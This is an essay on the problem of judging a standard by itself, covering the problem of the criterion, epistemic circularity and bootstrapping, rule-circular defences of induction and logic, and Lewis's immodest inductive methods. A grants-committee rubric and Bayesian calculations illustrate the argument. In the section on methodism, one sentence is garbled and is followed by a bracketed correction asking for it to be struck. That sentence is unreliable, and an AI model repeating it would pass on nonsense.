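# Self-reference and the limits of evaluating one's own standards

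## Applying a standard to itself

A standard is a rule, test or set of criteria for judging whether things are good, true or acceptable. An evaluator is anything that applies a standard, such as a person, a committee, a formal system of logic or a computer program. To judge whether the standard itself is good, the evaluator needs a standard, and the most readily available one is the standard in question. Using a standard to judge itself is called self-application. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity. Logicians met a version of it in 1931, when Kurt Gödel published his theorems on what a formal system can prove about itself, and committees and legislatures face it whenever they review their own rules.

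A small charitable foundation might have a five-member grants committee. Each spring the members score each proposal from 0 to 5 on each of four criteria: originality, feasibility, clarity and likely benefit. They add up the scores, rank the proposals and fund from the top until the money runs out. The criteria and the instructions for scoring them are the committee's rubric. One year a trustee asks the members whether the rubric is any good.

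### Four tasks behind one question

Checking the committee's scores doesn't evaluate its rubric. The chair might point out that a second member checks every score, but this only catches errors in single verdicts, such as adding up the marks on proposal 17 wrongly or misreading its budget. The members hold the rubric fixed and judge proposals by it, so they aren't applying it to itself. If the rubric gave marks for the length of the title, careful members could apply it for years without a mistake, even though it would be worthless.

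Checking reliability means asking how often the verdicts are right in the long run. The members might check whether the high-scoring projects they funded five years ago did better than those that barely qualified. Whether this applies the rubric to itself depends on how they measure success. If they count patents or cured patients, they are using another standard, which is also open to question. If they score the finished projects for originality, feasibility, clarity and benefit, they are testing the rubric with the rubric. Epistemologists call this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to support the claim that the source is reliable.

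The trustee, though, asked whether the rubric rewards the right four things and whether they should carry equal weight. The members apply the rubric to itself if they use its own criteria to answer, which they can do without noticing. Someone who has spent ten years marking proposals for originality will tend to think well of a rubric that rewards it.

Choosing the next standard differs slightly from evaluating the current one. The committee can conclude that its rubric is poor and stop there, but it needs a rubric for next spring's round, so it must choose one even if every candidate is bad. The choice involves self-application when the committee ranks the candidates, including the present rubric, by the marks they would earn under the present rubric. A fault in this year's rubric can then affect which one the committee chooses for next year.

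### The problem of the criterion

Suppose the committee refuses to judge its rubric by the rubric itself and wants an independent test. An obvious test is whether the rubric picks out the good proposals. But to use this test, the committee would need to know which proposals are good, and it adopted the rubric to find that out.

Philosophers call this trap the wheel, or the problem of the criterion ("criterion" being an older word for a standard). Sextus Empiricus used it against the leading schools of Greek philosophy in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a sceptic's handbook from the late second century CE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains that the Stoics and the Epicureans both claimed to have a criterion of truth. The Epicurean criterion consisted of primitive truths that the senses and feelings supply and that one has to accept without proof. The Stoics relied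 on a special class of impressions, so clear and distinct that they guarantee their own truth.

Sextus asked how anyone could settle whether such a criterion exists. *A taxonomy for controlling (in)consistency* (2026), a paper on formal logic, quotes the central passage, from his second book. Sextus argues that if nobody can decide the dispute, everyone should suspend judgement. Anyone who can decide it needs a criterion that the parties accept, but the parties disagree about whether there is one, so they would have to finish the argument before they could begin it. Sextus does not let them assume a criterion, and if they judge their criterion by a further one, he questions that one too.

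Sextus also compared the mind to someone who has never met Socrates and is looking at his portrait. That person can't tell from the portrait whether it is a good likeness, and Sextus thought the mind likewise can't tell from the reports of the senses whether they are accurate. The grants committee is in the same position with the proposals it turns down. It has the paperwork and the marks, but it can't check the marks against results because the projects never happen.

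The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm did most to bring the puzzle back into modern philosophy. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, a reprint of a 1973 lecture, borrows an illustration from Descartes. You can sort good apples from bad because good apples have a certain look, feel and taste. To sort good beliefs from bad, you first have to find a method, and since there are good and bad methods, you need a method for choosing methods. Most people would recommend observation, logic and the rest of science because they work, and would say we know they work because they produce good beliefs. The sceptic then asks why you needed the method if you could already recognise good beliefs.

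Chisholm reduces this to two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know? The problem arises if nobody can answer either question without first answering the other. The same problem can arise in areas other than knowledge. *The Problem of the Criterion*, Kevin McCain's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions Michael DePaul's moral version: which actions are right, and what are the criteria of right action? For the committee, the questions are which proposals are good and how to tell.

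### Cases, methods and doubt

One way off the wheel is to start from particular cases, an approach Chisholm calls particularism and favours. His model is the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who would hold up a hand, say that he knew it was a hand, and conclude that any theory of knowledge implying otherwise was wrong. We then work out criteria that fit the clear cases. One such criterion, which Chisholm takes from Augustine, is to trust the senses unless something about the particular occasion gives grounds for suspicion. A particularist committee would list a few past grants that everyone regards as triumphs and a few that everyone regards as a waste of money, then adjust the rubric until it gave the first group high marks and the second group low ones.

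Nothing supports the list, which is a deeper problem than opponents refusing to accept it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, a particularist who looks for reasons behind her starting cases has either replaced them with other starting cases or stopped being a particularist. Chisholm's positive argument is that "we do know many things, after all", which restates the assumption. Paul Moser tried to soften the view by making the starting judgements open to revision, but he still assumes them without support. The committee faces a practical version of this problem, since five people who learned their trade under the old rubric may agree about the triumphs because of that training.

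The alternative, which Chisholm calls methodism, is to start from a method and let it decide the cases. His examples are the empiricists John Locke and David Hume. For Locke, a belief is credible if it stands in the right relation to sense experience. Chisholm objects that this criterion is sweeping and arbitrary, an odd starting point for a philosopher who wants to proceed step by step from experience, and that Locke never explained how he arrived at it. He also objects that it rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. Hume applied it strictly and was left knowing little beyond his own present sensations, not even that there were trees, houses or other people.

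The arbitrariness objection seems to me-free ground on which both sides can meet; the lost apples are different.

[Correction: please strike the one-sentence paragraph just above, which I garbled. The text continues from here.]

The complaint about lost apples counts against Hume only if we already know that those apples were good, which is where the particularist starts. A committee member might want to fund whatever promises the most citations. If her rule excludes what her colleagues consider the best proposal in years, she can conclude that they are wrong about the proposal. Her colleagues can call this absurd, but they are then trusting their judgment of the case over her method.

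The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scepticism, which can seem to win by default, needs two assumptions: that neither question has an answer independent of the other, and that questions without independent answers have no answers at all. Some philosophers accept the first but reject the second, and propose adjusting cases and criteria against each other until they agree. The sceptic offers no argument against them, so he is assuming his conclusion like everyone else. This is why Chisholm concludes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question".

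That charge fits a sceptic who asserts that knowledge is impossible, but it fits Sextus less well. He said he did not mean to deny that criteria exist, which would be another dogma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gisela Striker's reading that he shows his opponents that, by their own standards, they ought to suspend judgement. A sceptic of this kind takes his premises from his opponents. He can also act, because Sextus allows him to follow appearances, custom and training without believing that they are correct. A committee of such sceptics would keep using last year's rubric out of custom. The position is consistent, but it does not answer the trustee.

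### Regress, circle or stopping point

The same difficulty appears if we keep asking for reasons. We justify the rubric, S₀, by citing S₁, then justify S₁ by citing S₂, and so on. If the sequence ends, the last item is a stopping point with nothing to justify it. If it never ends, either an item repeats, which makes a circle, or every item is new, which makes an infinite regress. When a standard rests on several reasons, the sequence branches, and the argument applies to each branch.

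The chair might argue that the rubric is good because it meets the foundation's guidelines for rubrics, that the guidelines are good because they follow a national code for funders, and that the code is good because of something else again. Sextus objects that such a regress has no starting point. A finite chain has the same problem, so it doesn't help that real foundations soon run out of codes. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI evaluation, explains why. It represents each evaluator by the differences it can perceive, so certifying one evaluator takes a sharper one. If there are finitely many differences to perceive, the chain of evaluators ends, but each step still depends on an evaluator whose adequacy nobody has certified.

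The chair then argues in a circle, saying that the rubric is good because it funds excellent research, and that we know the research is excellent because it scored 18 out of 20. A circle this small is easy to spot, but a larger one is harder to see. For example, leading researchers endorse the rubric, but they are leading researchers because they held large grants, and they held those grants because they scored well under the rubric. External review, meaning assessment by someone who neither wrote nor uses the rubric, might break this particular circle, though the trustee could then ask what standard the reviewer used.

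Finally, the chair asserts without argument that the foundation exists to fund original work. Sextus has several replies to a bare assumption. An opponent may assume the opposite with equal right, as a colleague who thinks the foundation exists to fund safe, useful work will do. If the assumption is false, whatever rests on it is unsound. And if assuming things can settle a question, the chair could simply assume that the rubric is good. The chair may say that some stopping points are better than others because they are more widely shared or harder to doubt. But that is a standard for stopping points, and the trustee can question it too.

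*A taxonomy for controlling (in)consistency* describes a family of logics that limit how far one can question one's own criteria. One can question a sentence's reliability, and the reliability of that reliability, but after that one takes the correctness of the criteria as known.

The argument proves that a chain of reasons must take one of these shapes, but not that all of them are worthless. Concluding that no standard is justified requires a further premise, roughly that a reason supports nothing unless an independent reason supports it. People who defend circles or stopping points reject that premise.

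### Passing and failing one's own test

A standard applied to itself can yield approval, which is called self-endorsement, or rejection, which is called self-defeat. The committee could try this by writing up its rubric as a proposal and using the rubric to mark it. If the members had copied the rubric from a neighbouring foundation, it would get 0 for originality, but that would be no reason to think worse of it.

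Lemos (2005), *Epistemology, Circularity in*, describes a crystal-ball gazer who, when asked how he knows that his gazing gives true answers, says that he looked in the ball. His answer gives us no reason to trust the ball. Yet we also check our eyesight partly by looking at things, and it passes. A good source and a hopeless one can both pass a test that relies on the source itself, so we can't use self-endorsement to tell them apart.

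Self-defeat seems more damaging. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) considers the rule that a statement is meaningful if and only if it is empirically testable. The rule is itself a statement, and no experiment could test it, so it is meaningless by its own standard. The rule's defender replies that it is a definition and that the test covers only factual claims. The paper's adjudication finds that he asserted this exemption without supporting it, which is fair. Still, the objection shows only that three claims cannot all be true: that every meaningful statement is testable, that the rule is a meaningful statement, and that the rule is untestable. It doesn't show which one to reject. Someone who narrows the rule to factual claims needs to justify doing so, but the narrower rule may be a good one.

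Sextus Empiricus accepted that his own formulas undermine themselves. "No more this than that" applies to itself along with everything else, and he compared it to a purgative drug that leaves the body together with what it flushes out. The formula fails as a doctrine, but it can still do what he wanted, which was to weaken the reader's commitment to other doctrines.

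## Using a source to vouch for its own reliability

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid said that if people doubted a man's honesty, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would say he was honest whether he was or not. Reid thought that anyone who uses reasoning to prove that reasoning is trustworthy makes the same mistake. We can usually ask a man's neighbours about his honesty, but it is hard to see whom we could ask whether reasoning or eyesight is reliable.

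### Circular without begging the question

The American philosopher William Alston coined the term "epistemic circularity". In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) imagines that you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and a friend wants to know whether you are right. The friend could look too, but that would use eyesight to test eyesight. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Even if ecology were advanced enough to calculate where the goldfinch must be, as astronomers once calculated the position of Neptune, it would still rest on observations. The senses also help us to predict and control events, which seems to be evidence that they are reliable, but we find out whether a prediction came true by looking.

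Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic, though he doesn't claim to have ruled out an independent proof that any of them is reliable.

Using a source to vouch for its own reliability differs from ordinary question-begging, where the conclusion is one of the premises. "The rubric is reliable, therefore the rubric is reliable" is a valid argument, but it gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose instead that someone lists a large sample of beliefs people have formed from their senses, notes whether each was true, finds that 97% were, and concludes that the senses are reliable. That conclusion is not among the premises, but the argument is still circular because the person relied on the senses to find out which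 beliefs were true.

We can't always detect epistemic circularity by reading the argument. A grants committee might say that 18 of its last 20 projects were excellent, and that its rubric therefore picks excellent projects. This argument is circular if the members used the rubric to judge the finished projects, but the wording doesn't show whether they did.

Alston partly defended track-record arguments. He argued that if the senses can give us good reason to believe something before we have any reason to think them reliable, then we can have good reason to accept every item in their track record, and that record supports the conclusion that they are reliable. But he conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could argue in the same way, so such a track record doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust.

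### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 suggests that a circular argument has a flaw beyond failing to persuade people who already doubt the source. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no information about whether it is reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, follows her case over ten days.

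On the first day the gauge reads "full", so Roxanne believes that the tank is full. She also sees where the needle is pointing, and from these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and again concludes that the gauge was right. After ten days she has a record of ten readings, all correct, and she infers by ordinary induction that the gauge is reliable.

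She reads the needle correctly, and her deductions are valid. But she has never put a dipstick in the tank or compared the gauge with the number of litres she bought. All her information about the tank came from the needle, so when she compared the two, she was comparing the needle with itself. A needle stuck at "full" would also have given her ten successes. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, which means building a track record for a source from its own reports. Her mistake can't be a failure to convince a doubter, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge.

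Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source, whether or not the believer knows the source is reliable. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, and so are her eyesight, her deductions and her inductions. A reliabilist therefore seems bound to say she has learned that her gauge is reliable, and Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism.

### Asking the source outright

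Barnett distinguishes Roxanne's procedure from a more direct one. Raymond is visiting an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks an islander whether he is a knight, hears "yes" and believes it. Barnett calls this self-verification. Roxanne has to construct the case for her gauge's reliability herself, because the gauge gives information only about fuel, whereas the islander tells Raymond directly that he is reliable.

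Roxanne's procedure will favour the gauge whatever the needle shows. But Raymond might have heard "no", since fools give that answer half the time, so a "yes" can carry some information. Barnett works out how much for another visitor, Carol, whose island has only knights and fools, in equal numbers. If she asked 100 islanders, all 50 knights and about 25 of the fools would say "yes". Of the 75 who said "yes", 50 would be knights, so the answer raises the probability that she is talking to a knight from 1/2 to 2/3.

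She would learn more by asking the islander about somebody else. If he told her that his neighbour was a knight, there would be a 3/4 probability that he was right. Fools are no worse at judging themselves than at judging others, but a fool who misjudges himself always claims to be a knight, while a fool who misjudges someone else may be calling a knight a fool or a fool a knight.

Keith DeRose defended Descartes's attempt to establish the reliability of reason by reasoning. He argued that reason could have undermined itself, so it is some evidence of reason's reliability that it didn't. Barnett replies that Descartes also worried that a demon had made his reason systematically wrong, and reason like that would endorse itself too. Raymond has the same problem because his island includes knaves. Suppose he initially thinks his source is equally likely to be a knight, a knave or a fool. A "yes"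 raises the probabilities of a knight and a knave from 1/3 to 2/5 each and lowers the probability of a fool to 1/5. Raymond still has no more reason to believe the islander's next statement than to disbelieve it.

### Too easy or impossible

Stewart Cohen framed the problem as a dilemma in 2002. Either a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, or it can't. Cohen calls such knowledge "basic knowledge", and *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alston, Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick and Ernest Sosa among the many philosophers who allow for it.

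Suppose they are right. Barnett shows where this leads in Roxanne's case:

1. Roxanne has good reason to believe that the tank is full on the first day.
2. If she does, she has good reason to believe that the gauge was right that day.
3. If she has that, she has good reason to believe that it made no errors in ten days.
4. If she has that, she has good reason to believe that it is reliable.

So she has good reason to believe the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked it. Anyone who accepts the first premise but not this conclusion has to reject one of the others, and Barnett argues that each is hard to give up. Rejecting the second means telling Roxanne that she may believe the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, but not that the gauge is right. The third looks more vulnerable because small risks of error add up. An author can believe each sentence in her book and still expect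 the book to contain a mistake. But the added risk is small over ten readings, since a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time will get ten in a row right about 99% of the time.

That leaves the final inference. If the gauge has five possible readings and shows one at random, it will be right ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts. If Roxanne had good reason to believe that the gauge was right ten times, it would be very strange for her to stay undecided about whether it is reliable.

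Suppose that a source can't give us knowledge until we know it is reliable, and that we can only learn it is reliable by first knowing that some of what it tells us is true. Together, these assumptions lead to scepticism. This is the problem of the criterion again, and checking one source against another only delays it, because we have a limited number of sources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this circle is worse than Roxanne's, since we would have to know something before we knew it. *In Defense of Epistemic Circularity* argues that if we reject all circular support, people who reflect on their sources would have no justified beliefs.

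Some philosophers try to stop the regress by denying that we have to learn about one source's reliability from another. Reid held that common sense tells us directly that our faculties are reliable, but then we can ask how we know that common sense is reliable. Crispin Wright thinks we are entitled to take some things for granted, without evidence, because inquiry would be impossible otherwise. Duncan Pritchard objects that this makes it sensible to trust our senses but gives no reason to think they are accurate, and a sceptic could agree with both points.

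Barnett would reject the first premise about Roxanne. He thinks her confidence in a reading should equal the gauge's expected reliability, which is the average of the reliabilities it might have, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. He applies this to a man whose barometer is either 95% or 100% reliable, with equal probability. The man should be 97.5% confident in each reading. If he treats every reading as certain, after a hundred days he will have convinced himself that the barometer is perfect. If he is 97.5% confident in each one, the readings alone never give him any evidence that it is.

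To avoid scepticism, Barnett suggests that we can trust our own faculties, unlike gauges and witnesses, without first having reason to think them reliable. He only sketches this part of his view. Even if he is right, his suggestion won't help the grants committee much, because a rubric is more like a gauge than a faculty.

### Attempts to keep the good circles

Cohen wanted to allow basic knowledge without letting us use it to establish that its own source is reliable. According to Markie's *Easy knowledge* (2005), Cohen's solutions require a distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. In Sosa's version, animal knowledge needs only a true belief from a reliable source, while reflective knowledge also needs some view of how reliable the source is. Cohen also limits what we can deduce from things we know, and denies that Roxanne can combine her basic knowledge with knowledge of herself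 to support an inductive conclusion. This stops the bootstrapping, but Barnett's point about the ten readings is a problem for it, because Cohen would have to accept that Roxanne knows about ten successes and yet deny that she can count them as evidence. Markie, who also accepts basic knowledge, says that Cohen's approach does nothing to solve one variation of the problem.

Michael Bergmann's reply depends on whether the person has a reason to doubt the source. If a man has reason to distrust his colour vision, he can no longer rely on the beliefs about colour that it gives him, so he can't use them to restore his trust. If he has no such reason, Bergmann thinks a circular argument may do no harm. This fits Reid's example, in which people have already questioned a man's honesty. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, it doesn't fit Roxanne, who is ignorant about her gauge but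 has no doubts about it. It would also have the odd result that the committee members could learn from the rubric that the rubric was good, provided nobody gave them a reason to doubt it.

In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Matthias Steup (2013) argues that if all epistemic circularity were bad, nobody could make a convincing case that memory, or even a car, is reliable. He thinks it is foolish to check a crystal ball by gazing into it, since we already know that crystal balls are unreliable, and dogmatic to trust a witness just because he says he is reliable. But when a witness has given a lot of testimony, Steup thinks we can judge his reliability by examining that testimony critically.

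Someone who testifies for two hours has many chances to contradict himself, so his consistency seems to be some evidence that he is reliable. But checking for contradictions exposes random errors better than systematic ones. Goldman noted that if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would notice. If it were systematically wrong, we might not. Similarly, a well-rehearsed liar may be just as consistent as an honest witness. We could compare his story with what we know from elsewhere, but then we would no longer be relying on his testimony alone.

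In *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*, Fleisher requires this kind of comparison. On his account, a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable method that has also agreed often enough with the person's other methods. He calls the second requirement method coherence. When engineers built the first radar speed gun, they probably tested it with a stopwatch and a measured stretch of road. Fleisher applies the same standard to all our methods, including the old ones. The tests don't have to be deliberate, and the person doesn't have to remember them.

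Roxanne fails at the first step, because she has never compared her gauge with anything. Most drivers pass it without trying, because they notice how much fuel they put in, or they run out when the gauge shows plenty. Crystal-ball gazing fails too. The gazer promises that you will meet a beautiful stranger this week, and by Sunday you can see that you haven't. If he keeps his predictions vague to avoid this, little that you later see or hear will support them.

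This is still circular, since we check touch by sight and sight by touch. Fleisher compares it to a group of people setting their watches by one another, with no master clock. He rightly thinks support from a whole set of methods is much better than a method's support for itself, but the watches can all agree and still be wrong. Fleisher accepts that even a brain in a vat, fed consistent false experiences by a computer, could satisfy the coherence requirement. It would fail the reliability requirement but could not find that out. How much we learn when two methods agree depends on how likely they would have been to disagree if one of them were wrong.

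### What a pass is worth

A test can support a source only if it could have counted against that source, and Roxanne's test couldn't have. Michael Titelbaum has proposed ruling out "no-lose investigations", which can't count against whatever they are investigating. Fleisher points out that this doesn't rule out asking a crystal ball whether it is reliable, because the ball might say no. So bad sources must also fail the test more often than good ones do.

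We can put numbers on this for the grants committee. Suppose that the trustee thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the rubric is good. The members check it by applying its own criteria to it. This self-check passes 95% of good rubrics, but it also passes 90% of bad ones, because people who have worked with a rubric for years tend to approve of what it rewards. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a rubric is good once it has passed:

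0.95 × 0.70 / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.935 ≈ 0.71

The trustee has learned almost nothing. If the rubric fails, the same calculation gives 0.035 / 0.065, or about 0.54. Suppose she hires an outsider whose check passes 90% of good rubrics and only 30% of bad ones. The two checks are easier to compare using 1,000 imaginary rubrics, of which 700 are good.

| Result | Good rubrics | Bad rubrics | Probability that the rubric is good |
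|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the self-check | 665 | 270 | 0.71 |
| Fails the self-check | 35 | 30 | 0.54 |
| Passes the outside check | 630 | 90 | 0.875 |
| Fails the outside check | 70 | 210 | 0.25 |

The outside check rejects slightly more good rubrics than the self-check does, but it is more informative because it catches 210 of the 300 bad ones, while the self-check catches 30.

The trustee learns more from the self-check when the rubric fails than when it passes. Her probability after a pass and her probability after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the 0.70 she started with. Otherwise she could predict which way the result would change her probability, and she should have changed it already. A pass, which happens 935 times in 1,000, raises her probability by about 0.01, while a failure, which happens 65 times in 1,000, lowers it by about 0.16. The failure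 changes her probability about fourteen times as much because it is about fourteen times rarer.

Even after a failure, the rubric is more likely to be good than bad (0.54), because the self-check also rejects some good rubrics. If it rejected good and bad rubrics equally often, she would learn nothing from a failure either.

The trustee also needs a rough estimate of how often bad rubrics pass each check, and she can't get it from the rubric. If the outsider trained with the committee and has the same blind spots, the true rate for the outside check may be much closer to 90% than to 30%.

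Repeating the self-check won't make up the difference. Even if each pass were independent, twenty consecutive passes would bring the probability to only 0.873, just short of what a single pass on the outside check gives. Five people applying the same four criteria to the same rubric will mostly repeat their first verdict, so later passes add very little.

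## Rules that recommend themselves and rules that reject themselves

Roxanne concluded from ten correct readings that her gauge was reliable. This was ordinary induction, which means expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. If somebody questioned that step, the natural answer would be that induction has usually worked, and has given us tide tables and eclipse predictions. But inferring from this that it will work next time uses induction again.

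Philosophers call an argument rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to support the claim that the same rule is reliable. The argument is circular because it relies on the rule to get from the premises to the conclusion. As in a track-record argument for the senses, the conclusion is not among the premises.

### Induction and its opposite

The philosopher Max Black defended a rule-circular argument for induction in the 1950s. His rule was roughly that if most of the As we have examined, in a wide variety of conditions, have been B, then the next A will probably be B. He applied the rule to its own past uses, arguing that because most of them had succeeded, the next one probably would too. Black thought this could properly strengthen our confidence in the rule, since the premise only reports what has happened so far.

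Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, replied that a hopeless rule can support itself in the same way. The counter-inductive rule is that if most As have been B, the next A will probably not be B. Someone who followed it would expect her next slice of bread to poison her because bread has always fed her. If the rule has failed in 90 of its last 100 uses, then by the same rule its next use will probably succeed.

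The two rules do differ in when they pass. If induction had failed 90 times in 100, the inductive rule would have predicted its own failure, so it could have failed the test. Counter-induction endorses itself only while it keeps failing, and a long run of successes would lead it to predict its own failure. This difference favours induction for anyone who takes past success as a sign of future success, but it won't persuade a counter-inductivist, who takes past success as a bad sign. Black's argument can reassure people who already trust induction that their rule doesn't condemn itself, but it can't help anyone choose between the two rules.

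Hans Reichenbach, who had taught Salmon, looked for a defence of induction that doesn't assume induction works. His straight rule estimates the long-run frequency of some kind of event as the frequency observed so far, and revises the estimate with every new case. If the frequency eventually settles near some value, the estimate must get close to that value, because that is what settling means. This argument is not circular, but it proves very little. A rule that guesses one half for the first million cases and then switches to the straight rule will also get close eventually, so the argument gives us no reason to prefer either rule, and we have to choose between them before the long run arrives.

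### The tortoise and modus ponens

Deductive logic has a similar problem. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles tells him that if the first two statements are true, the third must be true. The tortoise agrees and has Achilles write this down as another premise, but still won't draw the conclusion. He asks Achilles to add a further premise, that if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows, and so on forever.

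However many premises the tortoise accepts, at some point he has to infer something from them. He refuses to use modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". We could try to prove to him that it is valid. Suppose "if p, then q" is true. Then if p is true, q is true. Suppose p is true as well. Then q is true. But the last step uses modus ponens, so the tortoise won't take it.

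Paul Boghossian holds that an argument like this can still justify belief in the rule. On his account, we may use a rule without having an argument for it if following the rule is part of what it takes to understand some concept. Someone who accepts "p" and "if p, then q" but sees no reason to accept "q" hasn't understood "if". People who do understand it may use modus ponens without first justifying it, even to prove that modus ponens is valid. This defence doesn't extend to counter-induction, because understanding a concept never requires reasoning counter-inductively, and it isn't clear that it extends to induction either.

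It is hard to say which concepts count. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", with two rules for using it. The first lets us infer "p tonk q" from "p", and the second lets us infer "q" from "p tonk q". We can then infer "snow is white tonk the moon is cheese" from "snow is white", and "the moon is cheese" from that. If inventing a word were enough to license the rules for using it, we could prove anything.

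Boghossian must exclude "tonk", and can do so on the ground that it expresses no genuine concept, since no meaning would make both of its rules lead only from truths to truths. That seems right, but we need ordinary logic to work it out. Timothy Williamson objected that a trained logician might reject modus ponens for theoretical reasons, as Vann McGee did for certain complicated conditionals, and nobody would say that he doesn't know what "if" means. Boghossian may have explained how people with good rules come to be justified in using them, but his account doesn't give people with bad rules a way to discover that their rules are bad.

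### Immodest methods

Black and Salmon each asked whether a single rule supports itself, while the American philosopher David Lewis asked how a rule ranks itself against its rivals. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), he defines an inductive method as a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly we believe hypotheses. We can use such a method to estimate any quantity, such as the speed of a racehorse. The accuracy of an inductive method is also a quantity, so each method gives us a ranking of all the methods, including itself. But we have to decide which method to trust before we can use its ranking to choose one, just as we would with consumer magazines that rated themselves and one another.

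Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. Immodesty does little to recommend a method, since someone who uses a crystal ball to evaluate crystal balls also has an immodest method. But a method that lacks it undermines trust in itself. Suppose that a reader trusts *Consumer Bulletin* completely, and one month its editors rate *Consumer Reports* a best buy and their own magazine not acceptable. Her trust in the editors now requires her to stop trusting them. Similarly, someone who wants only accuracy should switch methods if, by her current method's estimate, a rival is more accurate. If the same is true of the new method, she should switch again. She can stop only when she reaches an immodest method, which is why Lewis calls immodesty a necessary condition for "stable trust".

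How much this helps us choose depends on how many methods pass. Lewis tried it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had devised. Suppose that there are k kinds of thing, and that we have examined s things, of which sᵢ belonged to kind i. The probability that the next thing belongs to kind i is then

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

This amounts to pretending that we have examined λ extra things, divided equally among the kinds. A large λ makes the method cautious. Suppose a bag holds red and blue marbles and we draw one, which is red. If λ is 20, the probability that the next is red is 11/21, or about 0.52. If λ is 2, it is 2/3. If λ is 0, which gives Reichenbach's straight rule, it is 1.

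Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error of a method's estimates, as Carnap had done, and showed that on any given sample, exactly one value of λ gives an immodest method. This seemed to settle the choice between methods, but when the sample is empty or contains things of only one kind, that value is 0. After drawing one red marble, someone using that method would be certain that the next one was red. Before drawing any, they would be certain that any two marbles in the bag had the same colour. Lewis thought no reasonable person would believe this. He kept the demand for immodesty and preferred to reject the measure of accuracy, partly because doing so avoided this result.

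Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations. Once we correct it, he argued, every admissible method in Carnap's family is immodest, whereas only one could be before. He concluded that the criterion "is of no value". Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, presented the change as a remedy: when we estimate a method's accuracy, we should ignore how well it would do in circumstances that our evidence has already ruled out. After drawing a red marble, for instance, we no longer care how the method would have done if the marble had been blue.

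### How the choice of penalty decides the result

The arithmetic of a single forecast shows how immodesty can be so easy to achieve. Suppose a member of the grants committee has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 that a project will finish on time. The foundation asks her to report a number between 0 and 1. Once the outcome is known, it gives her a penalty equal to the square of the difference between her number and the truth, which counts as 1 if the project finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't.

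If she reports 0.7, the gap will be 0.3 if the project is on time and 0.7 if it is late. Using her own credence, she can calculate the penalty she should expect:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If she reports 0.9 instead, she should expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. In general, someone with credence p who reports r should expect a penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when r equals p. So whatever her credence is, she expects to do best by reporting it.

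Now suppose the foundation charges her the gap itself instead of its square. Her average charge is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if she reports 1.

| Number reported | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If she treated the last column as advice about what to believe, she would go from 0.7 to certainty without learning anything about the project. Under the plain penalty, reporting her actual credence minimizes her expected penalty only if that credence is 0, 0.5 or 1, and at 0.5 this is only because every report has the same expected penalty.

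Her evidence is the same in both columns, so whether her credence endorses itself depends on the penalty. The philosopher James Joyce pointed out that 0.7 is sometimes clearly the right credence, such as when we know that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. A measure of accuracy that would have us abandon that credence must then be a bad one. This is a good argument for the squared penalty, but not an independent one, because it has us choose the measure to fit a judgement about which credence is right. Lewis reasoned in the same way when he gave up Carnap's measure because of the marbles.

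Under the squared penalty, even people who know very little expect to do best by reporting their own credences. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.7 that a project will finish on time, and her colleague has a credence of 0.2. He expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.2 and 0.41 for reporting 0.7. She expects 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.46 for reporting 0.2. If only one in five projects of this sort finishes on time, her average penalty for reporting 0.7 will be 0.41, almost twice what she expects, and she can't discover this from her own calculation.

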